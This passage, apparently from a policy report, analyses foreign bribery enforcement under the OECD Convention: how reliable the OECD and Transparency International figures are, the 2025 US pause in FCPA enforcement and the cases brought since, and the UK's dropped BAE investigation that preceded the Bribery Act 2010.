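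Parties must report convictions, acquittals and equivalent findings, but reporting settlements is voluntary. A country that settles most of its cases and does not report them would appear inactive. Reporting on related offences, such as false accounting and money laundering, is also voluntary, and the United States accounts for an even larger share of the reported sanctions for these. By the end of 2021 it had sanctioned 102 of the 109 companies punished for such offences in criminal proceedings, and 190 of the 192 punished in administrative or civil ones. American authorities do bring many accounting cases, but other parties may also have left theirs out of their reports.

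Administrative and civil sanctions for foreign bribery itself could change some of the rankings. By the end of 2021, Japan had imposed six on companies, the United Kingdom ten and the United States 94. Adding these to the criminal cases would count some companies twice. If there were no overlap, Japan's figure would rise from 0.6 to 2.4, slightly above Germany's, which would be 2.3. The United States would move further ahead, to 27.6.

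Differences in national practice also distort the figures, though less. France's total of 23 companies includes two that the courts convicted but did not punish. The Swiss figures cover federal cases and those that the cantons delegated to the federal attorney general, but not any that the cantons handled themselves. Brazil has no entry for companies in the criminal data, and its four sanctions against companies appear under administrative and civil cases.

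The OECD Secretariat tries to verify the data the parties send, but each party is responsible for its own numbers. At least one cumulative total has fallen, which can only happen if someone corrected the earlier data or changed the way of counting. By the end of 2021, the parties had imposed administrative or civil sanctions for foreign bribery on 209 individuals and companies, but three years later the figure was 201.

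Finally, a simple count gives large and small cases the same weight. The eight US corporate settlements of 2020 brought $2.1 billion in penalties, an average of about $260 million, while two settlements with foreign companies in 2021 brought $87.2 million in total.

### Transparency International's ratings

Transparency International has tracked enforcement independently since 2009, with a method that avoids some of these problems. It assesses a four-year period, so countries don't get credit for old cases. It counts investigations and charges as well as sanctions, treats several defendants in one proceeding as a single case, and includes foreign bribery cases that prosecutors bring under other laws, such as fraud or tax evasion laws. Experts in each country, mostly local lawyers, collect the data from officials and the press. The reports also cover large exporters outside the Convention,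 including China and India.

A country earns points for each step:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | 1 |
| Bringing charges | 2 |
| Bringing charges in a major case | 4 |
| Concluding a case with sanctions | 4 |
| Concluding a major case with substantial sanctions | 10 |

The points a country needs depend on its exports. For every percentage point of world exports, it must earn 40 points to rate as an "active" enforcer, 20 to rate as "moderate" and 10 to rate as "limited". An active enforcer must also have concluded at least one major case with substantial sanctions. The results for 2018 to 2021, from Dell and McDevitt, include the following:

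| Country | Points | Points needed for "active" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,360 | 392 | Active |
| Switzerland | 101 | 80 | Active |
| Germany | 206 | 296 | Moderate |
| France | 137 | 140 | Moderate |
| United Kingdom | 121 | 136 | Moderate |
| Italy | 31 | 100 | Limited |
| Spain | 23 | 76 | Limited |
| Brazil | 17 | 44 | Limited |
| Japan | 22 | 144 | Little or none |
| China | 0 | 464 | Little or none |

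Enforcement is concentrated in these data too. The United States concluded 145 of the 253 cases that ended in sanctions across the 47 countries and territories, or 57 per cent, close to its share of companies in the OECD's figures. It also concluded 48 of the 71 major cases with substantial sanctions, so its lead is not only due to many small settlements.

The number of active enforcers rose between 2015 and 2018, then fell. Transparency International's *Foreign bribery rages unchecked in over half of global trade* reported seven in 2018, up from four in 2015. The seven were Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together accounted for 27 per cent of world exports. In 2020 there were four, with 16.5 per cent of exports, and in 2022 only the United States and Switzerland remained, with 11.8 per cent. Dell and McDevitt accept that the pandemic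 delayed investigations and trials, but point out that the decline in many countries began before it.

The fall looks less steep when moderate enforcers are included. After the 2020 edition, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Transparency International report shows lacklustre enforcement of foreign bribery* (2020) that the share of exports under moderate enforcement had grown by more than the active share had shrunk. Together, the two categories covered about 31 per cent of world exports in 2018, 37 per cent in 2020 and 29 per cent in 2022.

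The thresholds also make small changes look large. In 2022 France fell three points short of the active category. Concluding one more minor case would have made it an active enforcer and raised that group's share of exports from 11.8 to 15.3 per cent. Two years earlier the United Kingdom had qualified as active with 147 points, three above the threshold.

Countries earn points for opening investigations and bringing charges, even if these produce no result. Spain rated as a moderate enforcer in 2020 with 45 points, 41 of them for investigations and charges, though it had concluded only one case in four years. In 2022 the Working Group found Spain's enforcement exceedingly low, which better reflects the risk that companies there faced.

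Revisions between editions are a more serious problem. The 2020 and 2022 reports both cover 2018 and 2019, but the 2020 report counts 16 new US cases in those years and the 2022 report counts 102. The United States is rated active with either figure, but Brazil's rating depends on which edition's figures are used. The 2020 report counts 18 new Brazilian investigations in those years, and the 2022 report counts only four. With the earlier figure, Brazil would have scored 31 points instead of 17 and remained a moderate enforcer. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which countries do a great deal and which do almost nothing, but a move of one category between editions is, by itself, weak evidence that a country's enforcement has changed.

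In 2026 Transparency International's *Foreign bribery enforcement* page still listed the 2022 edition as the most recent. Its ratings, like the OECD's figures to the end of 2024, predate the 2025 pause in US enforcement. The following sections cover countries with a range of enforcement records. The United States has brought most of the cases, and the United Kingdom, Germany and France have punished some of their largest exporters. In Brazil and Italy, cases have been undone or prosecutors have come under pressure. Japan and China export a great deal but punish very little foreign bribery.

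## The United States: the main enforcer and its pause of 2025

By the end of 2021 the United States had punished more companies for foreign bribery than all the other parties combined, so a change in its policy affects the whole Convention. In February 2025 President Donald Trump halted new cases under the FCPA. Prosecutors resumed work four months later with a smaller staff and with priorities tied to American interests. They have since brought fewer cases against companies and collected much less money.

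### Which companies the FCPA reaches

Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* lists three groups covered by the Act's ban on bribing foreign officials. "Domestic concerns" are US citizens and residents, and businesses that have their legal seat or main place of business in the country. "Issuers" are companies that have securities registered in the United States or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wherever their headquarters are. The ban also covers agents and others who act for either group. The third group is everyone else, who are covered only if they do something to further a bribe while on US territory.

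Congress added the territorial rule in 1998 to make the Act comply with the Convention, and also let prosecutors charge Americans who bribe entirely abroad. For a foreign issuer, prosecutors must show that someone used the US mail or another channel of interstate commerce to further the bribe. An email or a bank transfer can be enough, and dollar payments often pass through banks in New York.

Issuers must also keep accurate books and maintain adequate internal accounting controls. An issuer that records a bribe as a marketing expense breaks these rules even if nobody can prove who ordered the payment. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under the Act, and the SEC brings civil cases against issuers.

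Under these rules, the United States has also brought cases against other countries' companies. ABB, a Swedish-Swiss engineering group whose shares then traded in New York, agreed in December 2022 to pay more than $315 million over the bribery of an official at South Africa's state energy company. GOL, a Brazilian airline with a New York listing, agreed to pay over $41 million for bribing officials in Brazil. In Brazil this was domestic bribery, which the Convention does not cover, but under US law the officials were foreign. US totals therefore include some cases that a company's home state would not have counted as foreign bribery.

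Foreign companies have paid most of the largest penalties. In a letter to the US attorney general in February 2025, six former OECD officials cited a law firm's figures on FCPA cases from 2015 to 2024. Half of the corporate defendants and 62 per cent of the individual defendants were foreign. Eight of the ten largest recoveries came from foreign companies, which paid $6.1 billion of the combined $8.3 billion, or 73 per cent.

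The United States acted as a substitute for home states that did little enforcement. A Japanese or German exporter with a New York listing had to consider American prosecutors even if its own were inactive. An exporter with no listing, staff or payments in the United States was largely out of American prosecutors' reach.

### What produced the cases

The United States could use its broad jurisdiction because it had the staff to investigate and bring cases. In 2024 the Justice Department's FCPA Unit had 32 prosecutors, the SEC had its own specialised unit, and the FBI had squads in four cities that investigated corruption abroad.

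American law on corporate liability also helps prosecutors. A company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if senior managers knew nothing about it. A company that goes to trial therefore has few defences, and a conviction could cost it public contracts or bank credit, so nearly all companies settle. The October 2025 indictment of the voting-machine company Smartmatic was apparently the first FCPA indictment of a company in about 15 years, according to Segall, Drew and Sawyer (2026), in *Anti-corruption enforcement and compliance*.

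The Justice Department also rewards companies that report themselves. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, it will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses the offence, co-operates fully and fixes the problem promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still hand over its profits from the bribery, and the department publishes its decision not to prosecute. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can get a non-prosecution agreement of under three years and a fine 75 per cent below the bottom of the normal range.

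The insurer Liberty Mutual benefited from reporting bribery by its Indian subsidiary, which had paid officials at six state-owned banks about $1.47 million to send it customers. Liberty Mutual reported the payments in March 2024, before finishing its own investigation. In August 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute, and the company gave up the $4.7 million profit but paid no fine.

Such an offer attracts companies only if they think prosecutors might find out anyway. Whistleblower awards, which give informants a share of the money recovered, make that more likely. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that SEC awards slowed markedly in 2025, while the Justice Department extended its own pilot programme to cartel-related crime, customs fraud and immigration violations.

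The Working Group praised this system in its Phase 4 review of the United States, completed in 2020. But it asked for better protection for whistleblowers at unlisted companies, as Mondaq's *OECD Working Group Commends US Efforts to Improve FCPA Enforcement* notes. It also wanted the Justice Department to publish whether each settlement agreement had ended on schedule or been extended.

### The order of 10 February 2025

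Attorney General Pamela Bondi began the change on 5 February, her first day in office. She told the FCPA Unit to prioritise bribery that helps drug cartels and other transnational criminal organisations, and to shift away from cases without such a link. Five days later Trump signed Executive Order 14209, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025).

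Trump justified the pause mainly by arguing that prosecutors had stretched the Act "beyond proper bounds" and were punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations". He also argued that national security depends on American companies winning strategic advantages abroad, for example in critical minerals and deep-water ports. In his view, excessive enforcement interferes with the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs.

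For 180 days, the attorney general was not to open any new FCPA investigations or enforcement actions unless she made an individual exception. She also had to review every existing case and issue new guidelines. After that, she was to consider "remedial measures" for inappropriate past cases. She could extend the review by another 180 days, but in the end did not need to.

The order did not change the Act, which only Congress can do, and its instructions did not cover the SEC. A company that paid a bribe during the pause was still breaking the law and could face charges under a later administration. In April 2025 California's attorney general warned businesses that his office could treat FCPA violations as breaches of the state's unfair competition law. A bill in Congress, the FCPA Reinforcement Act, would allow ten years to bring cases.

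*President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), a White House fact sheet published the same day, reports 26 FCPA enforcement actions in 2024 and an average of 36 a year over the previous decade. These numbers do not show enforcement rising, since 2024 was well below average. Nor do they show whether prosecutors had come to interpret the Act more broadly, which was the other part of the complaint.

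### The guidelines of 9 June

Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ended the pause after 119 days by issuing the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). Their two stated aims are to limit "undue burdens" on American companies abroad and to target conduct that directly undermines US national interests. Prosecutors must weigh four factors, though the list is not exhaustive:

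- **Cartels.** A case gains priority if the bribery is connected to a cartel or another transnational criminal organisation, to its money launderers, or to officials who take its bribes.
- **Harm to American competitors.** Prosecutors ask whether the bribery deprived "specific and identifiable" US companies of a fair chance to compete, or injured them economically.
- **National security.** The most urgent cases involve bribery over key infrastructure or assets, in sectors such as defence and intelligence.
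- **Seriousness.** Large bribes, elaborate concealment and obstruction of justice count in favour of a case. Small courtesies and routine business practices count against it. Prosecutors should also consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to take the case.

Prosecutors must also focus on individuals who committed crimes, work quickly, and consider the disruption to a company's business and staff throughout an investigation. Every new case needs approval from the head of the Criminal Division or someone more senior. This is less demanding than Trump's order, which required the attorney general's personal authorisation.

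Under the guidelines, prosecutors are not to select targets by nationality. In a footnote, Blanche wrote that the most significant FCPA actions had been "overwhelmingly" against foreign companies, because foreign companies had committed the most blatant bribery. His account fits poorly with the order's portrayal of the law as mainly a burden on Americans.

The guidelines also refer to the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which makes it a US crime for foreign officials to demand or take bribes. The Convention leaves that side of the transaction to host states. Transparency International U.S.'s *Four Takeaways from the DOJ's New Guidelines* (2025) welcomed the reference, but by the end of 2025 the Justice Department had announced no charges under the Act.

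### Closed cases and lost staff

By 10 June 2025 the Justice Department had closed about half of its open FCPA investigations. It did not publish a list of them, but companies disclosed some of the closures to investors or the press. The law firm Paul, Weiss names seven companies that the department had stopped investigating, four of them foreign: the Norwegian oil company PetroNor, the Caribbean telecoms firm Digicel, the Canadian aircraft maker Bombardier and Toyota.

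The pause, presented as relief for American business, therefore also helped some of its foreign competitors. PetroNor's home state, Norway, was ready to continue because its economic crime authority had its own investigation. Toyota's case concerned suspicions that its Thai subsidiary or its agents had bribed senior judges in a dispute over import duties. Its home state, Japan, has punished very few companies for foreign bribery. The pause did not necessarily cause every closure. PetroNor said the Justice Department had cited both the executive order and what investigators had learned, and prosecutors also drop weak cases in ordinary years.

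The Justice Department ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements and one non-prosecution agreement early. GOL was released about a month early and ABB nearly six months early, but the chemicals company Albemarle was released after little more than half of its three-year agreement. The outside compliance monitorship of Glencore, a mining and trading group, ended more than a year early. The department said the companies had met their obligations. Such agreements have long allowed early termination, though the department had rarely used the option.

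Only one prosecution of individuals ended because of the review. Gordon Coburn and Steven Schwartz, former executives of the technology company Cognizant, were about to stand trial in a case dating from 2019. On 2 April 2025 prosecutors asked the court to drop the case, citing the order and saying that continuing was "not in the interests of the United States at this time". The judge dismissed the charges the next day and barred prosecutors from bringing them again.

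The FCPA Unit shrank from 32 prosecutors in 2024 to 22 in 2025, according to Justice Department figures. Transparency International U.S. had cited reports of only 15 in June. At the SEC, the chief and deputy chief of the specialised unit left in the spring, and the agency then appears to have disbanded it without an announcement. Lawyers across the enforcement division now handle any FCPA cases. These losses may outlast the policy, since a later administration could withdraw the guidelines in a day but would need years to rebuild an experienced team.

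### How many cases there were in 2025

The fall in company cases was steep. Paul, Weiss counts the Justice Department's corporate resolutions, meaning settlements and published decisions not to prosecute, as follows:

| Year | Corporate resolutions | Penalties and surrendered profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | about $459 million |
| 2024 | 9 | $1.1 billion |
| 2025 | 2 | nearly $123 million |

The SEC brought no FCPA cases in 2025. *FCPA Year-in-Review* (Parker, Holtmeier and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, counts seven Justice Department actions that year, two of them against companies, plus one decision not to prosecute. It calls this the lowest level since the firm began tracking in 2010.

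The two firms agree on the facts but classify them differently. Paul, Weiss includes the Liberty Mutual decision among its two resolutions and lists the Smartmatic indictment separately because that case is unresolved. Parker and colleagues list Liberty Mutual separately from their seven actions, which appear to be the Smartmatic indictment, a settlement with the telecoms company TIGO Guatemala and charges against five individuals. The White House's figure of 26 actions for 2024 is broader than either firm's count of company cases because it covers both the Justice Department and the SEC and is not limited to company settlements.

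The Justice Department's claim that it was still applying the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) firmly depends on what it counts as enforcement. It cited Liberty Mutual, which it had not prosecuted, and the September 2025 conviction of Carl Zaglin, a uniform supplier who had bribed Honduran officials and had been charged before the pause. Juries convicted three FCPA defendants in 2025, so the year looks more normal when measured by convictions than by new cases.

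### Enforcement since the pause

Segall and colleagues list the company cases that the Justice Department brought or settled between the end of the pause and August 2026.

| Company | Date | Outcome | Amount | Link to the new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual (US) | August 2025 | Not prosecuted | $4.7 million | None apparent |
| Smartmatic (UK) | October 2025 | Indicted | Case pending | Unclear |
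| TIGO Guatemala | November 2025 | Deferred prosecution | over $118 million | Drug money funded some bribes |
| Balt (France) | March 2026 | Not prosecuted | about $1.2 million | None apparent |
| Scoular (US) | July 2026 | Deferred prosecution | $10 million | Some bribes benefited people linked to cartels |

Together, the two resolutions of 2026 brought in about $11 million, roughly 1 per cent of the 2024 total. A single large case could change that. Press reports in December 2025 suggested that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE might pay over $1 billion, but no such settlement is on the list.

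The priorities have influenced these cases but have not fully determined them. Scoular, which trades grain and other farm goods, paid bribes to get trains across the Mexican border and did not know that some of the money reached people connected to cartels. In another case against a Mexican businessman living in Texas, the department alleged cartel ties in its first press release but later removed the reference. A jury convicted him in December 2025, but the judge overturned the verdict in April 2026 after a dispute over translated messages.

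The Balt case looks more like the co-operation that the Convention intends. Executives at the American subsidiary of Balt, a medical device maker, allegedly bribed a doctor at a French state hospital. Balt reported the conduct, and the Justice Department co-ordinated with French prosecutors in deciding not to prosecute the company. A significant reason for that decision was the compliance requirements that the French prosecutors set for Balt. The department did indict a former executive and a sales consultant.

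American authorities accused Gautam Adani, an Indian industrialist, and his relative Sagar Adani of scheming to bribe Indian state officials with hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 2026 the two men settled with the SEC for $18 million without admitting liability, and a week later the Justice Department moved to drop its criminal charges.

The SEC has used the FCPA in 2026, but mostly in cases that don't involve bribery. It applied the Act's accounting rules to the food processor Archer-Daniels-Midland and the electronics manufacturer Key Tronic without accusing either of bribery. It also closed several long-running corruption investigations. The recovery in the SEC's use of the Act is therefore much smaller if only bribery cases are counted.

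Trials and guilty pleas of individuals have continued. In August 2026 a New York jury convicted Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker, over bribes for a power plant contract in Ghana, and in October the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Two other defendants pleaded guilty that month, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Charles Finkel had paid a Brazilian tax official more than $14 million, which helped his employer win and keep contracts with the state mint. Jald Jensen had worked for BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company that settled in 2012. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, but police in Panama did not arrest him until May 2026.

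Because FCPA cases take so long, these convictions mostly reflect decisions made before 2025. The closed investigations and departed prosecutors will lead to fewer cases around the end of the decade. The drop will appear even later in the OECD's totals, which include sanctions only once a case is over.

### Whether the law handicapped American companies

The White House argued that the FCPA prevents American companies from doing what their international competitors commonly do. American companies made the same complaint in the 1980s. The other parties to the Convention have since outlawed foreign bribery too, but enforcement is still uneven, so an American company may still lose a contract to a rival that is unlikely to be prosecuted at home for paying a bribe.

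The six former OECD officials, three of them past chairs of the Working Group, replied that the pause would hurt the companies it was supposed to help. The FCPA covers many of their foreign competitors, and the foreign share of large penalties suggests that it is enforced against them. Companies can also cite the Act when they refuse to pay bribes, so officials abroad might demand more if they thought it had lapsed. Other countries could enforce their own laws against American companies. The former OECD officials argued that the United States should instead resume vigorous enforcement and press other governments to do the same.

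Transparency International U.S.'s *Pause on Enforcement of Foreign Anti-Bribery Law Threatens a Dangerous Race* (2025) added that companies that pay bribes tend to face repeated demands, and that people in the host country suffer. It gave the example of an American company that sold several vulnerable countries mobile hospitals made from junk parts during the pandemic, in deals widely thought to have involved bribes.

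The penalty figures are good evidence against the idea that prosecutors single out Americans, although half of the corporate defendants were American. They are weaker evidence on competitiveness, because they leave out compliance spending and the contracts companies never bid for. The claim that the Act protects companies from extortion is plausible, but the former officials offered no measurement of it. The White House did not measure lost business either, and uneven enforcement elsewhere is at least as good an argument for pressing other governments to enforce their laws as for stopping enforcement at home.

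### The test of Article 5

The executive order is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which bars prosecutors from weighing national economic interest or relations with other states. Trump gave the competitiveness of American companies as a reason to stop opening cases, and told the attorney general to protect "Presidential foreign policy prerogatives" when reviewing existing ones.

The administration could argue in its defence that every prosecution service ranks its work, that the Convention sets no minimum number of cases, and that Article 5 protects individual prosecutions from interference without dictating general policy. This argument supports moving staff to cartel cases fairly well, but it is weak support for ordering a general halt on economic grounds, because those grounds then influence every case the order covers. It does not justify the Cognizant decision at all, because prosecutors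 dropped a particular case under that order and cited the national interest.

The guidelines are harder to judge. The instruction to ignore nationality and the preference for serious cases are both consistent with Article 5. Transparency International U.S. objected to weighing "collateral consequences" for companies, which it called highly unusual in American criminal law. But the department had already considered such consequences when settling cases, and under the guidelines it considers them from the start of an investigation.

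The factor about injured American companies creates the most difficulty. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) noted that the department had generally not considered US economic interests when deciding whether to open a case, and compared the guidelines with the text of Article 5. In the department's favour, prosecuting a foreign company that used bribes to beat an honest American competitor serves the Convention's purpose.

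But suppose an American company bribes an official and beats only French and Korean bidders. It has injured no American competitor, so its case would get lower priority under this factor than the same bribe by a French company that beat an American one. Prosecutors could therefore favour American exporters without considering the briber's nationality. The cases since June 2025 do not show this pattern, since they include both American and foreign companies. However, any bias would be in the department's choices about which investigations not to open, which outsiders cannot see.

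### The Working Group's response

When the pause began, the Working Group had already finished its main Phase 4 reporting cycle for the United States, having assessed the country's follow-up in October 2022 (OECD 2022). The next full review would have to wait for Phase 5, so any earlier response had to come through the Group's regular plenaries. On 19 February 2025 Transparency International (2025) wrote to express deep concern and urge the Group to take up the matter at its next meeting.

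At the plenary of 11 to 14 March, the American delegation gave an oral update on the order. Other parties expressed concern about what it might mean for the Convention, and the Group invited the United States to report back in June. The OECD's public summary covers the discussion in three sentences and attributes the concern to "other Parties", not to the Group as a whole. The Group was firmer with Spain, Norway and Denmark at the same meeting, but the cases are not quite comparable, because those countries had fallen short over several years, while the American order was a month old and its guidelines had not been written.

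The Group held its next plenary from 24 to 27 June, according to the OECD's *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers* (2025). The pause had ended two weeks earlier, so the Group could examine written guidelines instead of an open-ended halt. The issue shifted from whether the United States would enforce the Act to how it would select cases, which is harder for other governments to assess from Paris. The Group met again in December 2025 and in March and June 2026, and its next plenary begins on 8 December 2026.

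The Group adopts monitoring reports by consensus minus one but takes its other decisions by full consensus, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page. It is therefore unclear whether the United States could block a critical statement made between reviews.

The United States has left a separate system of anti-corruption peer review. On 28 September 2026 it notified the Council of Europe that it was withdrawing from the Group of States against Corruption, which it had joined in 2000 (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift*, 2026). Only Russia and Belarus had left before. The group monitors different standards, and leaving it does not affect American duties under the OECD Convention.

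## The United Kingdom: the dropped BAE investigation and the law that followed

The fullest legal argument over Article 5 took place in Britain, 18 years before the American pause. In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and corruption, dropped an inquiry into the arms company BAE Systems after Saudi Arabia threatened to end security co-operation. Two courts and the Working Group examined the decision, but none settled what Article 5 means. The affair helped produce the Bribery Act 2010, one of the strictest foreign bribery laws among the Convention's parties.

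### The investigation and the threat

The SFO opened its inquiry in July 2004 into suspected bribery by BAE over Al-Yamamah, a series of contracts dating from the 1980s under which Britain supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. BAE maintained that the Saudi state had approved any payments, which would have made them lawful commissions. The best record of what followed is the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), which draws on documents the government released during the case.

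In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers asked the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, to stop the investigation, warning that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade, for Typhoon fighter aircraft. Goldsmith, the minister who supervised the SFO, asked his colleagues for their views on the public interest and reminded them of Article 5. The Cabinet Secretary's reply still cited the Typhoon sale and the relationship with Saudi Arabia, along with counter-terrorism. The SFO's case controller advised that economic and political consequences had to be irrelevant, because any large defence inquiry would have them. In January 2006 Goldsmith and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, decided to continue.

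By July 2006 the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. According to the claimants in the later court case, Prince Bandar bin Sultan then told the prime minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon contract and withdraw intelligence and diplomatic co-operation unless the investigation stopped. The government did not dispute this account in court, though the judges noted that the prince had not had a chance to give his own.

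Wardle was at first inclined to resist. He changed his mind after meeting the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times and hearing that "British lives on British streets" were at risk. On 8 December the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Goldsmith. Blair acknowledged that Article 5 ruled out economic and diplomatic considerations, but he mentioned his concern about the Typhoon contract anyway and based his argument on national security. Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December, giving the danger to national security as his reason. Goldsmith doubted that the evidence would support a conviction, but Wardle disagreed.

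### How the courts treated Article 5

Article 5 bars prosecutors from considering the effect on relations with another state, but does not mention national security. Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, asked the High Court to rule the decision unlawful. They argued that Wardle could not rely on a consideration the article does not mention, and that he had in any case acted because of relations with Saudi Arabia. The government replied that a risk to life is separate from the effect on relations, even if a breakdown in relations would cause that risk.

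In April 2008 two judges in the High Court agreed with the government that Article 5 allows prosecutors to consider national security. The article begins by preserving each party's own rules on prosecution. The Working Group had reviewed British, Canadian and German rules that allowed for security concerns, apparently without objecting. The judges also relied on an older international ruling that a treaty whose meaning is in doubt should not be read as limiting a state's right to protect itself.

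But the judges saw that this reading could leave Article 5 with little effect. Intelligence sharing is part of the relationship between states. A government that wants to protect its officials from investigation will threaten whatever the other state values most, and losing a powerful government's friendship nearly always carries some security risk. Wardle said that the effect on relations "per se" had not influenced him, but the judges found that this did not explain how he had separated that effect from the security risk.

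The claimants proposed the necessity test from general international law. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and the state cannot be the sole judge of whether these conditions are met. The judges could see no way other than this test to separate security from diplomacy. Britain would probably have struggled to meet it, because the court had no evidence that anyone had tried to persuade the Saudis to withdraw their threat.

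The judges still declined to rule on Article 5. They reasoned that the dividing line must be the same for every party to the Convention, and that the parties had given the Working Group the job of drawing it. They also didn't need to rule on Article 5, because they had already found the decision to drop the investigation unlawful under domestic law. In their view, an independent prosecutor could submit to a threat only after showing a court that there was no alternative.

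The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the judgment on 30 July 2008. According to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), Lord Bingham called the no-alternative rule novel and unsupported by authority. He said the court should instead ask whether Wardle had stayed within the wide discretion Parliament had given him, and held that he had. He doubted that a responsible prosecutor could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale thought Wardle did have a choice, and The Corner House's *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008) quotes her calling the outcome "extremely distasteful".

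The Lords avoided interpreting Article 5 for different reasons. British courts do not normally apply a treaty that Parliament has not written into domestic law. In earlier cases, however, they had checked an official's understanding of a treaty when the official claimed to have followed it. The legal blog Head of Legal describes Lord Brown's opinion as the best explanation of why the Lords did not do so here. The earlier cases involved a treaty with its own substantial body of case law, whereas the Anti-Bribery Convention has no court. A British ruling would also have limited the government's freedom to negotiate a common interpretation in the Working Group. The Lords found it enough that Wardle's view of Article 5 was tenable.

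Wardle had also testified that he would have stopped the investigation even if he had thought that doing so breached Article 5, and the Lords relied partly on that statement. The Working Group's examiners found this especially worrying, because a prosecutor could likewise claim that he would have dropped a case to protect the national economic interest, even if he had thought that this breached Article 5.

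### The repeat review of 2008

In January 2007 the Working Group had expressed serious concern about the decision to drop the investigation. Two months later it ordered a repeat review, led by Canada and France, which also covered Britain's failure to reform its bribery laws. The OECD's annual report for 2008 called this the group's highest-profile examination yet. The resulting report, the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), appeared in October, less than three months after the Lords' ruling.

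Both courts had deferred to the Working Group on the meaning of Article 5, but the examiners thought a report on one country was the wrong place to interpret it. They assumed for the sake of analysis that national security could be an exception, and considered how prosecutors should act when a permitted reason and a forbidden one both favour dropping a case. They called for "strict scrutiny" of the permitted reason, with closer checks the stronger the forbidden reason is.

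The British decision fared badly under this approach. Wardle had relied mainly on the ambassador, who appeared to have had a role in the Typhoon negotiations. The SFO never consulted the security services directly, and Goldsmith seems to have consulted them only on the day he announced the decision. He later reported their view that the Saudis "might" withdraw co-operation, which left the likelihood unclear. Officials had told the Saudis that the SFO was independent, but apparently did not repeat this after the threat. The examiners found no evidence that Britain had considered consulting its allies or seeking help through international bodies.

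Strict scrutiny is more practical than a definition of national security, because reviewers can check whom a prosecutor consulted and which alternatives the government tried, but they cannot see the prosecutor's motives. It requires documents, though, and many in this case became public only because two campaign groups went to court. The government had left many of the Working Group's 125 written questions unanswered.

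Much of the report concerned the old bribery law, a patchwork of statutes from 1889 and 1906 and an offence developed by judges. The 1906 Act treated bribery as an agent's betrayal of an employer, or "principal". A company could therefore argue that the official's principal had consented, and Goldsmith had doubts about the BAE evidence because of this possible defence. The examiners considered such a defence contrary to the Convention.

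Companies were also hard to convict, because prosecutors generally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In a large firm, the people who arrange bribes are rarely that senior. The OECD (2008) noted in its announcement of the review that Britain had not successfully prosecuted a company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the Convention. Britain's first conviction of an individual for foreign bribery came only that summer. The managing director of a small security firm received a five-month suspended sentence for paying £83,000 to two Ugandan officials.

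The Working Group demanded quarterly reports on new legislation. It also warned that further delay could justify closer checks on British companies, an early form of the due diligence warning.

### BAE's settlements in 2010

The SFO never reopened the Saudi investigation, but American prosecutors pursued BAE. In February 2010 the company announced settlements with American and British authorities. In the United States it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included making false statements to the government about its anti-bribery controls, and it paid a $400 million fine. The American court papers described benefits BAE had given a Saudi official with influence over fighter purchases, but prosecutors did not charge the company with bribery.

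In Britain BAE admitted only that it had failed to keep adequate accounting records for a radar sale to Tanzania. It agreed to pay £30 million. The court imposed £500,000 of that as a fine, and the rest went to benefit the people of Tanzania. The American penalty was more than eight times the British total. In return for the plea, the SFO ended its remaining BAE investigations. The sentencing judge criticised the breadth of the immunity the SFO had granted.

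### What produced the Bribery Act

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, 18 months after the repeat review. The Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform in England and Wales, had already called the old offences uncertain and inconsistent in 1998, so the idea of reform did not come from the Working Group. The government accepted the need for change in 2000 and published a draft bill in 2003, but abandoned it after a parliamentary committee sharply criticised it.

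The domestic process had achieved little on its own. The main change, a 2001 amendment stating that the old offences covered foreign officials, followed criticism from the Working Group in 1999. Transparency International UK complained in *OECD report deplores UK anti bribery record* (2008) that ministers had promised a new law in June 2000 and were still promising it for "next year". As late as 2005, the government maintained that existing law complied with the Convention. It referred bribery law back to the Law Commission in March 2007, three months after the BAE decision and shortly before the Working Group examined Britain's progress.

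The effects of the scandal and the international pressure are hard to separate, because the BAE decision was one reason for the repeat review. The Working Group's influence is clearest on corporate liability. The government had argued that the Convention did not require stronger rules for companies, and the Law Commission's 2007 consultation made no concrete proposals for them. In November 2008, a month after the review, the Commission proposed making companies liable for negligently failing to prevent bribery. Parliament then adopted a stricter version that did not require proof of negligence. Britain would probably have modernised its bribery offences eventually, but the Working Group very likely sped this up and deserves much of the credit for the corporate offence.

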